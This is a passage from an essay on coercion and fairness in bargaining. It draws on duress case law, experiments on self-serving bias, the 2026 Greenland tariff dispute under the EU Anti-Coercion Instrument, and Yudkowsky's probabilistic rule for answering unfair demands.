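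Whether pressure is improper depends on the relationship and the timing. Two companies can bargain hard with each other, but a trustee may act improperly just by gently persuading a beneficiary to accept a deal that benefits the trustee. Kiener and Patterson point out that Austin could properly have asked Loral for higher prices before the two companies made a contract, but not halfway through it.

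Kiener and Patterson set no limit on price, but one of their examples depends on it. A manufacturer needs a machine part at once to meet a government deadline. Its regular supplier has the part and demands five times the usual price. They call this plainly coercive, even if paying would hurt the manufacturer almost as much as missing the deadline.

They explain the example with two measures from Feinberg. Coercive pressure is the difference between the cost of refusing and the cost of complying, and coercive burden is the sum of the two. Suppose missing the deadline would cost the manufacturer $100,000, and the higher price would cost it an extra $90,000.

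| Price of the part | Cost of complying | Cost of refusing | Coercive pressure | Coercive burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual price | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Five times the usual price | $90,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 |

A larger demand reduces the pressure to agree, because agreeing becomes almost as bad as refusing, but it increases the burden. In their account, the size of the demand is therefore part of the burden.

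Price may matter more than Kiener and Patterson acknowledge. If the supplier charged the usual price, nobody would accuse it of coercion, even though the manufacturer would have the same deadline and the supplier could make the same threat not to deliver. Only the price differs, so the price must help to disqualify the supplier. Kiener and Patterson can answer that the supplier exploits the emergency by charging a high price. But a court would then need to know which prices are exploitative, and Kiener and Patterson leave that to the norms of each relationship.

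The example also fits awkwardly with the rest of their theory. They say that companies disqualify themselves by causing another company's distress to exploit it, but this supplier didn't cause the breakdown. Under the Restatement, a supplier who merely discovers that a customer is desperate can keep the high price.

### How far the law supports a fair-share test

If courts used a fair-share test, the largest overcharges should be the most likely to fail. The cases don't follow that pattern.

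| Case | Amount demanded | Amount to compare it with | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dold v Murphy* | about AUD 10.9 million | AUD 6.9 million, a share in proportion to his holding | 1.6 | demand stands |
| *Alaska Packers* | $100 | $50 or $60, the agreed pay | 1.7 to 2 | demand fails |
| *Alf Vaughan* | £82,000 | £34,000, the debt on the vehicles | 2.4 | demand stands |
| *The Port Caledonia* | £1,000 | £200, the court's salvage award | 5 | court reduces it |
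| *Batsakis* | $2,000 | $25, her valuation of the loan | 80 | demand stands |

The fishermen lost even though they asked for at most twice their agreed pay, while Batsakis won after asking for up to 80 times what he had lent. The outcomes differed because the company already had a right to the fishermen's work at the lower price, but nobody owed Demotsis a loan. Where the target has no such right, courts usually reject a high price only if a special body of law sets a default, as in salvage, or if the speaker also did something wrong.

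The law therefore gives the fair-share view limited support. The American rule comes closest, because it treats some lawful threats as duress only if the resulting exchange is unfair. But an unfair exchange is never enough by itself, and threats of violence or prosecution are improper even when the exchange is fair.

A demand can be unfair even if a court enforces it. Lord Hodge accepted that English law leaves a good deal of objectionable conduct unchecked, and thought Parliament should decide when to regulate it. Judges have to give reasons that future buyers and sellers can rely on, and they can establish what a contract says far more easily than how two strangers should divide $3,000. The car buyer would almost certainly lose in court, but he can still think $7,500 is unfair and refuse to pay it.

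## Why the two sides draw the line in different places

The car seller may think that the buyer is the one making threats. If she believes that $7,500 is fair, then a buyer who says "$6,500 or I walk away" is asking her to give up $1,000 that she regards as hers. She and the buyer can both apply the same test correctly and accuse each other of making threats, without either of them lying.

### Disputes over the default

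In Armstrong's model of extortion, whoever chooses the default largely decides who counts as the extortionist, and his examples show how easily the two sides can choose different defaults.

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States blockaded Cuba after discovering Soviet nuclear missiles there. The Americans' default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. In their view, the Soviet Union had made them worse off by installing the missiles, and by demanding their removal they were asking only for what they had before. The Soviet government assumed that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey, so it saw the blockade as the threat.

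Armstrong suggests that once Soviet ships were sailing towards the blockade, the default seemed to be nuclear war. Almost nothing could then count as extortion, because no threat could leave anyone worse off than that. He raises the same problem with a case where one person has all the water and another has all the food. If the default is that both die, the owner of the water can demand nearly everything the other has and still claim to be doing a favour, but the same demand is extortion if the default is a trade that keeps both alive.

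The second dispute is over a pay cut in a declining industry. Suppose workers earn $25 an hour, and management says it will close the plant unless they accept $22. The union argues that the company's long-standing policy of decent pay makes $25 the default, so management is threatening the workers with something worse. Management answers that the default is a profitable company, and that falling pay is normal when an industry shrinks. If that makes $22 the default, a union that threatens to strike for $25 is trying to extract an extra $3 an hour.

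The people Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler surveyed might have sympathised with both sides, since they thought workers were entitled to their usual wage and firms to their usual profit. A declining industry may not earn enough to cover both. Armstrong also asks whether a provisional understanding becomes the default for further talks. If the two sides had nearly settled on $23.50, a union that went back to asking for $25 might look like the aggressor, although it was only repeating its first demand.

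In the third example, a photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple for a lot of money. The couple call this blackmail because their default is that nobody has such pictures. But suppose they had walked into a photograph he was taking of someone else, and a magazine would pay him $500 for it. His default is that he sells his work, so if he asks the couple for $500 to keep the picture private, he is only covering the loss of that sale.

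Armstrong then makes the case harder. The photographer might choose places where lovers meet, hoping for extra cash. Or he might have no such plan, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs, leaving only those who catch couples. Each of those left can truthfully say he wasn't looking for anyone to blackmail, but the couple can reply that he would be in another trade if people like them didn't pay.

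Armstrong concludes that picking a default matters more than picking exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. That is reasonable for people who will deal with each other for years. For example, workers who know that their pay follows profits can save in good years. In a single dispute, though, the choice of default is worth money, so negotiators try to shift it. One of Armstrong's negotiators says that he personally has no objection, but he can't be sure of controlling his army when it arrives. He is presenting an attack as the default, which will happen unless the other side helps him prevent it.

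### How a role changes what seems fair

That negotiator probably knows what he is doing. Experiments suggest that people also favour themselves without noticing.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment based on a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the injured motorcyclist, suing for $100,000, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knew the other had. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material, with a reward for accuracy. Each also said what settlement would be fair.

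The pair then had 30 minutes to agree. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the driver had to pay the judge's award of $30,560.

In the researchers' earlier experiments with this case, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged almost twice the drivers'. The motorcyclists also put a fair settlement higher than the drivers did, and pairs with a larger self-serving bias were less likely to settle. The 1997 experiment showed the same link. The motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that didn't. The students gained by guessing accurately, so they probably believed their own figures.

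A link of this kind doesn't prove that bias causes deadlock, because stubborn people might both make extreme guesses and refuse to compromise. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 experiment that addressed this problem. Some participants learned their role before reading the evidence. Others learned it only after they had read the evidence, guessed the award and judged what was fair. Stubborn people should have been about equally common in both groups, but those who knew their role from the start settled less often.

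Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that experiment on computers. Knowing one's role again made settlement less frequent, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still count the replication as a success because the results were in the same direction as the original's. They traced the effect to participants giving more weight to the legal arguments that helped their own side. How often this prevents a settlement is uncertain.

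Babcock and colleagues also tested a remedy. They told half the pairs that disputants often overlook their own side's weaknesses, and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | No list | Listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

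In earlier work, just telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. The list may have worked partly because students took it as a hint to be more accommodating, a risk in any experiment of this kind.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews some evidence from real negotiations, a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other school districts were comparable to their own, a question that often matters in arguments about pay. A union that picks well-paid districts for comparison is in effect choosing a default. The researchers found self-serving bias here too, and it was related to impasse. Autor cautions that negotiators may have answered strategically and that the study was not an experiment.

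### Sincere people with different rules

Even someone with no stake in a dispute needs a rule for dividing the money. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues had people produce money before dividing it. Each player chose how much to invest, but the experimenters set the rate of return. The researchers estimated how common three ideals of fairness were among the players.

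Suppose Ana invests $300, which doubles to $600, and Ben invests $100, which quadruples to $400, so they have $1,000 to divide. The amount invested represents effort, because each player controls it.

| Ideal | Ana's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (strict egalitarian) | $500 | $500 |
| Shares by effort (liberal egalitarian) | $750 | $250 |
| Shares by output (libertarian) | $600 | $400 |

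If Ana believes shares should match effort and Ben says "half, or no deal," she thinks he is demanding twice what he is due. If she holds out for $750, Ben, who believes in equal shares, thinks she is trying to take half of his share. Both have calculated correctly under their own rules. Under the fair-share view, each would call the other's demand a threat, unless their group has already settled on one of these rules.

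Groups often haven't agreed on what is fair. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness Across the World* that the most common view in Western countries is meritocratic, meaning that people should keep gains from merit but not from luck. Libertarian and egalitarian views also had substantial support in many countries. The study concerned inequality in society, which people may judge differently from a private deal.

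Ana and Ben have each chosen the ideal that pays them best, which should make both of them suspicious. Babcock and colleagues recount an older experiment in which participants imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. On average, participants said the second worker should get $35.24 if they were that worker, and $30.29 if it was somebody else. The same hourly rate would give the second worker about $35.71. People therefore gave themselves almost the full hourly rate, but gave others an amount about halfway between that and equal pay of $25 each.

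Two people can also agree on a rule but disagree about whether the past counts. In an experiment reported in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations* (Dezső and Loewenstein, 2019), pairs of players first did a simple task for pay. For some pairs, one coin toss decided which player got paid, so one won at the other's expense. For the rest, each player had a separate toss. All the players then took a quiz, put the earnings into a common fund and bargained over how to divide it.

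When the same coin flip had made one player a winner and the other a loser, 22 percent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 7 percent when the players had won and lost on separate flips. Losers on a shared flip thought they deserved 35 percent more than they had earned in the quiz, to make up for their earlier loss. The winners thought each player should get back what they had contributed.

Dezső and Loewenstein had asked neutral spectators about the same divisions and rewarded players for matching the spectators' answers. For the shared coin, the spectators would have given losers 54 percent more than their quiz earnings, which was more than the losers themselves thought fair. When the coins were separate, the losers asked for 14 percent extra and the spectators would have given them 6 percent. So a mediator who assumes that the truth lies halfway between two accusations will sometimes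 be unfair to the side that was nearly right. (Only 23 spectators judged the shared-coin cases, so the exact percentages are rough.)

Dezső and Loewenstein distinguish selfish bias from self-serving bias. A selfishly biased bargainer knows that their claim may not be objectively fair and will give up some of it to get a deal. A self-servingly biased bargainer is convinced that their claim is fair and refuses to compromise. Gächter and Riedl call such a sense of entitlement a "moral property right". They found that it affects opening offers, concessions and whether people reach an agreement, independently of what anyone legally owns. Someone who believes they have such a right will see a demand for part of their claimed share as an attempt to take their property.

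### The Greenland tariffs

Governments accuse each other in the same way. On January 17, 2026, President Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on eight European countries, starting February 1. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the rate would rise to 25 percent on June 1 and stay there until a deal for the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland", a semi-autonomous Danish territory. The next day, the eight countries jointly warned of "a dangerous downward spiral". EU Council President António Costa spoke of the bloc's "readiness to defend ourselves against any form of coercion" (BNN Bloomberg, *Europeans reeling as Trump imposes tariffs on 8 countries over Greenland dispute*, 2026).

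The EU has a legal definition to test that word against. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, economic coercion has two parts:

- A country outside the EU applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment, to make the EU or a member state adopt, change, stop or refrain from a particular act.
- In doing so, it interferes in their "legitimate sovereign choices".

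The first part is easy to establish. Trump threatened tariffs and said what would end them. Only Denmark could agree to sell Greenland, but he targeted all eight countries for opposing American control of the island, according to *US allies in western Europe warn of dangerous spiral over Greenland tariffs* (Dazio, Leicester and Cook, 2026). Taking a public position counts as an act under the regulation. Britain and Norway are outside the EU, so the regulation protects only the other six.

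The second part depends on the default and on what Denmark owed. In the European account, the default was that Greenland would stay Danish and the existing EU-US trade agreement would hold, and Denmark owed the United States no territory. Costa said the tariffs were incompatible with that agreement. The eight countries added that they were already committed to Arctic security and that a Danish-led military exercise there threatened nobody. If this account is right, Trump was threatening to take back something already promised to get something he had no claim to, much as Austin did when it stopped delivering parts to Loral.

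NewsX's *Cannot Be Blackmailed* (2026) reports that Trump cited strategic concerns about China and Russia and called Greenland critical to American national security. This suggests that the American side's default was one in which the United States remains exposed for as long as Denmark keeps the island. A defender of the tariffs could add that every country sets its own tariffs, so Europeans have no right to sell cheaply to Americans, and that Trump was proposing to buy Greenland rather than take it for nothing. Raising tariffs would then resemble the car seller's "no sale".

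Under the regulation, the EU must also consider how severe the measure is, whether it belongs to a pattern, how far it encroaches on sovereignty, whether it serves an internationally recognised concern, and whether the other country first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The best American argument is that the measure serves a recognised concern, since the regulation's examples include international peace and security. But a real danger in the Arctic wouldn't by itself oblige Denmark to sell, and whether to give up territory is clearly a matter of sovereignty. The announcement therefore seems to meet the definition, even if Trump's fears were sincere.

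The EU's definition of coercion depends on the target's right to refuse, not on how the two sides divide a gain. An offer for Greenland backed by the tariffs would therefore still be coercion, however generous the price.

However, the EU judges its own case. The Commission may invite the accused country to comment, but EU governments, meeting in the Council, decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. They can fail to declare real coercion, or declare it where there was none. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 policy paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, argues that political hesitation blocks the instrument at this first vote, and proposes letting the Commission make the finding.

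If the Council finds coercion and talks fail, the Commission normally notifies the other country that EU measures will apply unless the coercion stops. This notice is also a conditional demand, backed by restrictions on trade or investment. An American official could call it interference in his country's sovereign choice of tariffs. The EU would answer that international law allows proportionate countermeasures against a wrongful act, but that answer works only if the United States departed first from the proper default.

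### Signs that a judgment has gone wrong

A default is more suspect if the person judging the demand chose it after hearing the demand. A union that has compared itself with the same ten school districts for years has a better case than one that draws up a new list when the board makes an offer. The European default in the Greenland dispute is less suspect on this count, because the trade agreement and Denmark's position in Greenland both came before the tariffs. Choosing late isn't always dishonest, since people often have no reason to think about the default until someone challenges it. A long-standing default can also be unjust, as in the case of the car seller who slashed tyres for ten years.

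It is also a bad sign if the judge would reject the same standard with the roles reversed. An American who said that no country may put nuclear missiles so close to a rival had to explain the American missiles in Turkey, and a Soviet official who resented those missiles had the same trouble defending the Soviet ones in Cuba. Ana can ask herself whether she would still favour shares by effort if she had invested $100 and Ben $300. The participants who judged the lawsuit before learning their role were in roughly this position. But the comparison has to keep any relevant differences between the roles, so a parent can defend a child's curfew without agreeing to one.

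The easiest mistake to check is counting only one side's costs when working out a fair share. Suppose the car seller has spent $1,000 on advertising and showing the car. She proposes to take that out of the $3,000 surplus first and split the remaining $2,000, which puts the price at $7,000. But the buyer has also spent $1,000, on travel and inspections, which the seller may never have asked about. If each of them recovers $1,000 and they split what is left, each gets $1,500 and the price returns to $6,500.

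## Answering a demand that exceeds the fair share

Suppose the buyer has checked his reasoning and still thinks $6,500 is fair, and the seller still wants $7,500. Paying would leave him $500 better off than refusing, so he should pay if the seller chose her price without considering how he would respond and nobody will ever learn what he did. But sellers usually do consider how buyers will respond, so a buyer's policy can affect the price they ask.

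### Three policies

If a seller knows that a buyer will pay any price that leaves him some gain, she can ask for $7,999. If she knows that he never pays more than $6,500, she does best to ask for exactly that. Always refusing an excessive price therefore looks like the better policy, but it works badly when people honestly disagree. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, points out that if two people each reject anything below their own idea of a fair share, a disagreement of one cent can leave both with nothing. (His example of bargaining without a market is a used car with the same two values as this one.)

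His alternative is to accept an excessive demand some of the time. Let F be the gain the buyer considers fair for the seller, D the gain she demands, and p the chance that he accepts. If a refusal leaves her with nothing, she gains p × D on average, so the demand doesn't pay as long as

p < F / D

The seller's fair gain is $1,500 and she is asking for $2,500, so p must be just under 0.6. The buyer could draw a number from 1 to 100 and pay only if it is 59 or lower.

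| Buyer's policy | Seller's average gain from asking $7,500 | Buyer's average gain | Best price for a seller who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | $2,500 | $500 | $7,999 |
| Always refuse more than $6,500 | $0 | $0 | $6,500 |
| Accept slightly less often than F / D | $1,475 | $295 | $6,500 |

If someone proposes to keep $6 of $10 and give you $4, the fair gain is $5 and the demand is $6, so you accept with a probability just under 5/6. At 83 percent, the proposer averages $4.98 and you average $3.32. Yudkowsky makes the probability fall slightly faster than F / D, the fair gain divided by the demand, so that a greedier proposer always averages a little less.

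In *Planecrash*, children learn this rule by dividing sweets. An unfair offer may be an honest mistake, so the responder makes it unprofitable but otherwise tries to save the deal. The children's teachers stress that the aim isn't to retaliate.

### When both sides think they are being fair

The table shows what happens if the seller sincerely believes the fair price is higher than the buyer thinks it is. The true figures are slightly lower, because the buyer accepts with a probability slightly below F / D.

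| Price the seller thinks fair | Chance of a sale | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,600 | 94% | $1,500 | $1,313 |
| $7,000 | 75% | $1,500 | $750 |
| $7,500 | 60% | $1,500 | $300 |

Under the probabilistic rule, a buyer and seller who disagree slightly about the fair price lose little, whereas a buyer who always refused would get nothing in any of these cases. One reader objected that a fixed limit gives the seller as much reason to be fair, and that a chance of success may tempt an optimist to try a high price. That is true of a seller who is only trying her luck, but the probabilistic rule works better with a seller who sincerely believes her price is fair.

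An earlier version of the idea, in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), doesn't use randomness. You may accept less than your fair share, but only if the other side also ends up with less than its own. Suppose a shop would buy 100 chairs at a price that gives the maker a fair gain of $10 each, but the maker insists on a gain of $12.50. The shop can buy 79 chairs, so that the maker gains $987.50 instead of $1,000. This fails if the maker can sell the other 21 elsewhere on the same terms.

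Armstrong suggested a less wasteful method, in which each side gets what the other thinks it is due. The car seller would gain $1,500 and the buyer $500, and $1,000 of the surplus would go to waste. The buyer does better than under the probabilistic rule. But the seller gets $1,500 whatever price she calls fair, so she loses nothing by exaggerating. One reader complained that this lets her punish the buyer without losing anything herself, while another thought Yudkowsky's extra penalty for exaggeration was itself blackmail.

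### What the other side gets after a refusal

Often a refusal doesn't leave the proposer with exactly nothing. If she gets R when the responder refuses, her average gain is p × D + (1 − p) × R. To keep this below F, the responder needs

p < (F − R) / (D − R)

| Demand | Fair gain (F) | Gain demanded (D) | Gain after refusal (R) | Accept less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 for the car, no other buyer | $1,500 | $2,500 | $0 | 60% |
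| $7,500 for the car, a dealer offers $6,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 | $1,000 | 33% |
| "I won't swerve", in the game of chicken | 2 | 5 | −100 | 97% |
| "$500 or I slash your tyres" | $0 | $500 | −$50 | 9% |

A dealer makes it safer for the seller to ask too much, so the buyer has to refuse more often. (If he thinks the dealer's offer raises the fair price to $7,000, the limit is 67 percent.)

In this version of chicken, a crash costs each driver 100 points. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin for who swerves is fair and gives each driver 2 on average. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve 97 percent of the time. The stubborn driver then averages 1.85, less than from the coin toss.

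Giving in 97 percent of the time is much safer than never giving in, but a driver who follows this rule still loses about 4 points on average, compared with 1 for always swerving. Accepting that extra risk makes sense only if it stops enough other drivers from making the same threat.

The tyre threat is different because the fair payment is nothing. The victim should pay less than one time in eleven, and never if the seller would lose nothing by slashing the tyres. Under the same formula, people should often accept a greedy price but almost always refuse extortion. The formula produces these different results only because someone has already decided what each speaker is due.

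### If the proposer commits too

The seller can also adopt a policy, such as vowing never to take less than $7,500, whatever the buyer's policy is. In a discussion of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about using the rule in practice, one reader imagines a proposer who fixed a low offer before hearing who the responder was. The responder can still roll dice to decide whether to refuse, but refusing can't improve the offer.

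According to causal decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, a responder should consider only what the choice will cause, and so accept even $1. Yudkowsky defends logical decision theory, which also considers that the proposer may have predicted the choice before making the offer. On his view, the responder should respond to the offer itself and ignore how firmly the proposer is committed to it, because if a firm commitment got a better response, every proposer would make one.

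Yudkowsky applies the same standard to greedy responders. If a responder will accept only $9 of $10, the proposer should offer the $9 no more than 55 percent of the time, so that the responder averages less than $5. The rule doesn't apply to nature. A farmer shouldn't reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since nobody set the yield by predicting the farmer's response. A price that a shop assistant can't change is different, because the assistant's employer chose the price and decided who would have to defend it.

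Critics answer that the situation is symmetrical, because the buyer and the seller each want a policy that doesn't yield to the other's, so that the other will give way on price. The rule doesn't show which of them will adjust, and Yudkowsky says that nobody has formally derived the solution. Buyers might have the advantage if they agree among themselves to resist, but sellers can also organise.

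Writers on advanced AI disagree about how much this matters. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that intelligent agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks the usual arguments for this view are overconfident. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* finds no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would settle on compatible ideas of fairness.

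For people, there is an experiment. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena divide €12 in pairs, over 16 rounds with a new partner each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. There were three versions:

- an ordinary ultimatum game
- a game in which responders could first bind themselves to reject anything below an amount they chose
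- a game in which both players could bind themselves at the same time

A purely selfish responder who can make a binding commitment should insist on €10. Real responders insisted on an average of about €6.45, and by the last round they earned an estimated €2.30 more than responders in the ordinary game. When both sides could commit, nearly all players eventually asked for €5 or €6, and almost every pair reached a deal.

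Equal power to commit therefore doesn't have to end in deadlock. But €12 has an obvious equal split, while the car buyer and seller disagree about which price is fair.

### Unknown gains and second offers

To use the formula, the buyer needs to know what the seller gains, and the seller has a reason to mislead him about it. If her lowest price is really $6,500, the equal-division price is $7,250 and he can accept $7,500 up to 75 percent of the time.

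In a simple sale, a buyer can avoid rewarding an excessive price without knowing the seller's true limit, provided that she has nobody else to sell to. Under equal division, her fair gain is half the surplus, and she can't demand more than the whole surplus, so F / D is never less than one half. The buyer can therefore avoid rewarding an excessive price by accepting just under half the time, though he will also reject some fair prices.

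No such lower limit applies when the demand comes with a threat of harm. The usual advice is for the target to refuse if it knows nothing about the other side's gains, or to give in so rarely that it is sure the other side doesn't gain by making the threat. The target first has to check that the statement is a threat and not a warning.

Second offers are a harder problem. Suppose a proposer asks for $9 of $10 and, if the responder refuses, offers an equal split. If the responder accepts the first offer half the time and always accepts the second, the proposer averages $7 and the responder $3. The car seller could likewise ask for $7,500 and drop to $6,500 after a refusal. If the buyer accepts the first price 60 percent of the time and otherwise accepts the second, the seller gains $2,100 on average and the buyer gains $900.

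The general formula explains the mistake. After a refusal, the seller still expects her fair $1,500, so R equals F and the limit on p is zero. The buyer should always refuse an excessive first price if he knows a fair one will follow. He can explain his policy, make counter-offers, and use the dice only for her final price.

The buyer may not know which price is final, though. He could announce that he won't reopen talks after refusing an excessive price, but sellers sometimes have good reasons to return with a better offer. The seller may have found other buyers less keen than she expected, or learned that the car needs repairs. If the buyer refuses to reopen talks, he may lose a good deal, and if he agrees, the next seller may pretend to have learned something new. Nobody in these discussions has found a rule that allows honest second offers without also rewarding tactical ones.

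### Using the rule with real people

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried the rule at work. Before the annual review, the employee told the boss that they would certainly stay if they got the top rating, with 90 percent probability if they got an average one, 70 percent if they got a below-average one, and 50 percent if the company put them on an improvement plan. The boss gave an average rating. The employee rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed.

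The employee ran a risk analysis team at a financial technology company, where colleagues were used to thinking in probabilities. One reader warned that elsewhere people might take this for a nasty game and stop trusting anyone who played it. The boss also didn't see the die. Someone who rolls in private can ignore an inconvenient result, so the other side has to trust them or find a way to check.

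Another critic objects to using incentives at all. The critic considers even a threat that leads to a fair result manipulative, because it changes the other person's circumstances so that their own values lead them to do what you want. The critic prefers negotiation, a dialogue that helps each side make an informed choice.

This is a reasonable objection to beginning with the dice. The buyer and seller may be able to settle the matter by comparing similar cars or explaining their assumptions, and the students who listed weaknesses in their own case settled far more often. But if the seller still wants $7,500 after they talk, the buyer has to choose whether to pay, refuse or draw a number, and each choice gives future sellers some reason to ask for more or less.

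### Does announcing a refusal work?

Most people don't roll dice to decide whether to accept an unfair offer, but a proposer who meets a stranger still can't be sure the offer will be accepted. Yudkowsky compares his rule with acceptance rates from an experiment in which pairs divided $10.

| Offer to the responder | People accepted | Yudkowsky's rule accepts just under | Proposer's average gain with real people |
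|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 100% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | 83% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | 71% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | 63% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | 56% | $1.80 |

People refused low offers much more often than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggests this could be a response to "doves", who nearly always accept $3. If some responders are doves, proposers may offer $3 in the hope of meeting one, so everyone else has to refuse more often to make that offer unprofitable.

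Anger may be a simpler explanation. *Threats and Anger* (Battigalli, 2020) cites a 1996 study in which responders' reported anger predicted refusals better than how unfair they thought the offer was. An angry person may carry out a threat that a calculating person would drop because it would hurt them too.

Experiments on announced threats have given mixed results. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019), in *Threats*, describe a study by Rachel Croson and others in which responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were also more likely to reject low ones. In a study by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, by contrast, participants carried out only one of the five threats they had a chance to carry out.

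Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, ran a larger test with 294 participants, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. In a typical round, the first player could share, which gave her $7 and the responder $13, or grab, which gave her $17 and left him $3. After a grab, he could accept his $3 or punish her by destroying both players' money. Sharing always gave the responder more than half, so the experiment didn't test equal division. In half the sessions, the responder could send a message before the first player made her final choice.

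Their theory measures frustration by how far the best result still available falls short of what a person expected. A responder who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10. The more frustrated he is, the more he wants to reduce the other player's money, so giving up $3 to destroy her $17 can seem worthwhile. If he expects a threat to work, he will be more frustrated if she ignores it, which makes the threat more credible.

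| | First players who shared | Responders who punished a grab |
|---|---|---|
| All games, no messages allowed | 41% | 30% |
| All games, messages allowed | 58% | 30% |
| Two-stage game, message contained a threat | 66% | 43% |
| Two-stage game, other message | 46% | 18% |

Allowing messages clearly led to more sharing. The evidence that threats cause punishment is weaker, because responders chose whether to threaten, and those who said they were willing to punish unfairness sent more threats. The link between threats and punishment remained when Dufwenberg and colleagues compared messages from the same person, but people may have sent threats in the rounds when they already meant to punish.

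The threats also worked better than the actual rate of punishment justified. Responders needed to punish grabbing 53 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the amounts, to make it unprofitable, but after a threat they punished it 43 percent of the time. First players seem to have overestimated the danger. In two-stage games with messages, they put the chance of punishment at 60 percent on average, while responders' stated plans averaged 45 percent.

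First players in the two-stage game shared far more often when punishing cost the responder less. When it cost $1, 68 percent shared without messages and 85 percent shared when messages were allowed. When it cost $5, the figures were 8 and 25 percent.

In a longer version of the game, the first player had to grab twice, and the responder could write to her only after the first grab. When the responder sent a threat, 55 percent of first players backed down and shared, compared with 34 percent after any other message. The car buyer is in a similar position to the responder once he has heard "$7,500 or no sale".
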